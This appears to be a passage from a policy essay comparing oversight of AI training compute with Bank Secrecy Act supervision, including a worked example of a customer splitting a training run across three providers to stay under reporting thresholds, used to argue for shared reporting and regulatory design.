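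A register of providers would be easier to build than a list of jewelers, because few companies make the most advanced chips. Heim and colleagues suggest recording each sale and transfer of these chips. The 2023 executive order instead required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster at that threshold, running at a third of its peak speed, would take about 35 days to train a model that requires 10²⁶ operations. A cluster half as fast could train the same model in about 70 days without being reported. Registration should therefore start well below the size of cluster that most worries the government.

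The agency that conducts examinations should be able to impose small fines as well as large ones. Egan and Heim also wanted the regulator to be able to order a provider to stop serving a customer who had broken the rules. During a training run, that power would matter more than a fine, because a customer fined afterward would still have the finished model.

The BSA has a single channel for reports, but not every examiner has been able to use it. A compute scheme could give every supervisor access to its database from the start, while logging searches and limiting them to the supervisor's own work. These controls would matter because the database would contain commercial secrets about a few rival companies.

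The manual would have to specify how providers count operations. Suppose a customer rents 50,000 H100 chips for 90 days. A provider that assumes they run at 34 percent of peak speed would record about 8.3 × 10²⁵ operations, below the 2023 threshold. A provider that assumes 45 percent would record about 1.1 × 10²⁶ and file a report. Without a common method, one supervisor could accept the first count and another the second, even though the use was identical.

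The lead agency would need the right to step in when other agencies use their independent powers, or at least the right to use its own powers in the same case. Other supervisors should also have to tell the lead agency about serious findings they have decided not to pursue, which FinCEN's 2026 proposal would not require.

### A training run split among three providers

Suppose Congress requires providers to report any customer who uses more than 10²⁶ operations and divides supervision by type of provider. Commerce supervises the large public clouds, the Energy Department supervises data centers on federal land, and a state agency supervises smaller companies that it licenses. This hypothetical division resembles the way the BSA assigns businesses to different examiners.

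A customer who wants to train a model with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations without anyone reporting it could set up three companies, each renting chips from a provider under a different supervisor. The customer could use the providers at the same time or move the partly trained model from one to the next.

| | All three at once | One after another |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chips at each provider | 30,000 | 90,000 |
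| Days at each provider | 90 | 30 |
| Operations at each provider | 5 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Clue a provider might notice | Heavy data traffic to other data centers | Use fast enough to reach the threshold in 60 days |

No provider files a report, because each sees only half the computing power that would trigger one. The first fault in this scheme is therefore the reporting rule, and merging the three supervisors would not fix it, since the merged agency would receive no reports either.

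Egan and Heim suggested that providers set internal warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. If the law also made them report the first warning, all three providers would do so, though only as the customer finished with each of them. Dividing the reports among agencies would then do harm, because each agency would see only one company that had used half the threshold, with nothing obviously wrong. A search of a single database containing all three reports could reveal that the companies had the same owner.

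The search would work only if the providers had identified the real owner. Egan and Heim expected FinCEN's company ownership database to help with this, but FinCEN has since exempted nearly all of the businesses the database covered, so providers would have to collect and verify the information themselves. They could also compare customer lists directly, using methods that reveal only the names that appear on both. Egan and Heim warned that antitrust law might restrict such sharing between competitors, and recommended that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission publish guidance.

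Whether the match is useful depends on when it is made. If the customer used all three providers at once, reports at the halfway mark would arrive on about day 90, when the training was over. Reporting the rate of use would give an earlier warning, which is why Heim and colleagues recommend measuring it. If the customer used the providers one after another, the first two reports would arrive by day 60, in time to stop the final stage. But Commerce might discover the match and have no authority over the third provider. If it had to refer the case to another agency, and that agency took 208 days, FinCEN's average in 2008 for the first stage of a referral, the training would have ended months earlier.

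Heim and colleagues doubted that customers could easily split runs in this way. They reasoned that a new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing power as the last, so if the threshold sat just above current models, a customer would need more than ten providers with enough chips. The argument is good for a run of 10²⁷ operations, but this customer could stay below the threshold with only two providers. Anthropic's disclosure that it advanced the frontier with less than 10²⁶ operations also weakens the assumption that better models need much more computing power. The linked data centers provision in BIS's November rule apparently would not cover a customer that moved between unconnected providers, even a Chinese one.

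### How compute differs from finance

The IRS is responsible for hundreds of thousands of businesses, while Heim and colleagues named nine of the most notable large cloud and data-center companies. An agency could visit every provider of that size each year, so oversight of computing power need not have the decades-long gaps between examinations that the IRS has. The number of firms would grow if the law covered all cloud infrastructure, as BIS proposed in 2024, or included resellers. An agency overseeing only the largest training runs would have few firms to examine.

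Those firms would resemble HSBC more than a check-cashing shop. They are large, technically sophisticated and important to the government that supervises them. A regulator might defer to them or depend on them for expertise, and would be more likely to do so if it had few firms to watch. Egan and Heim worried about this kind of regulatory capture and wanted the government to bring in outside experts.

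Unlike banks in 1970, cloud companies have no existing examiners who could also check customer records. Congress could therefore choose the oversight structure, but it would not have several thousand trained examiners to rely on. Congress would probably have to pass a law in any case. Heim and colleagues note that the emergency powers behind the 2024 proposal cover foreign customers, and that existing law gives the government no lasting way to check domestic ones.

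The shortage of technical staff is a stronger argument for giving oversight to a single agency than anything in the BSA record. An examiner might have to judge whether a provider can tell AI training from other work. Heim and colleagues cite a study in which software distinguished among ten types of AI workload with 95 percent accuracy. They caution that the tests used more uniform conditions than a real data center, and that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high when mistakes are reported to a regulator. Few people can evaluate such a system, and three agencies competing to hire them could each end up with too few.

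Sharing information would also be harder than in banking, where regulators can share confidential findings if they sign the right agreements. Some information about dangerous customers or foreign military projects would be classified, so a state examiner without a security clearance could not see it. The federal government could tell a state to look closely at one provider without explaining why, but the state would have to act on trust. This favors federal control of cases involving national security, but it is a weaker reason to keep states away from routine checks of customer records.

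Much of the relevant computing power is in foreign facilities that U.S. examiners may have no right to enter. BIS can set conditions on the chip exports it approves, but it has no direct authority over chips from another country's makers. Its November rule added license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion. Heim and colleagues propose an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, but they expect some governments to attract business by regulating lightly. They also suggest that a provider could report a foreign customer to that customer's own government if it is a close ally. This would ease privacy disputes but divide oversight further, and someone would still have to notice a customer that split its work between countries.

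### One agency or several

The best case for a single agency is that large training runs are rare, easy to split and over within months. To find and stop them, an overseer needs all the reports in one place, people who understand them, and the power to act quickly. A single agency could also give providers one set of instructions. These advantages come mostly from how AI training works and would exist even if Bank Secrecy Act supervision had worked perfectly.

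On the other hand, a single agency can reverse a policy entirely with one decision, as Commerce did when it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. It can also have a conflict of interest, as Britain's professional bodies did. A department that handles both industry opportunity and risk, an arrangement in which Heim and colleagues saw a benefit, could be reluctant to act against a valuable company. A second regulator that did not depend on the industry's success could act when Commerce hesitated, as New York did with Standard Chartered.

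The work also requires different skills. Expertise in export licensing does not qualify BIS to test whether a model can help someone build a weapon or to judge a company's cybersecurity. Specialist agencies could do those jobs while sharing one register and one set of reports. In the split-run example, sharing would prevent reports from being scattered without putting every examiner under the same officials.

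Having several agencies would be most useful if they could act independently on the same facts, and least useful if each had only part of them. The bills in Congress are therefore right to leave stronger state laws in place, but they would also need to address what information regulators share. If a developer reported a stolen model to New York within 72 hours, the new federal regulator might be the only body able to find out which data centers were running it, so it would need to see New York's report the same day.
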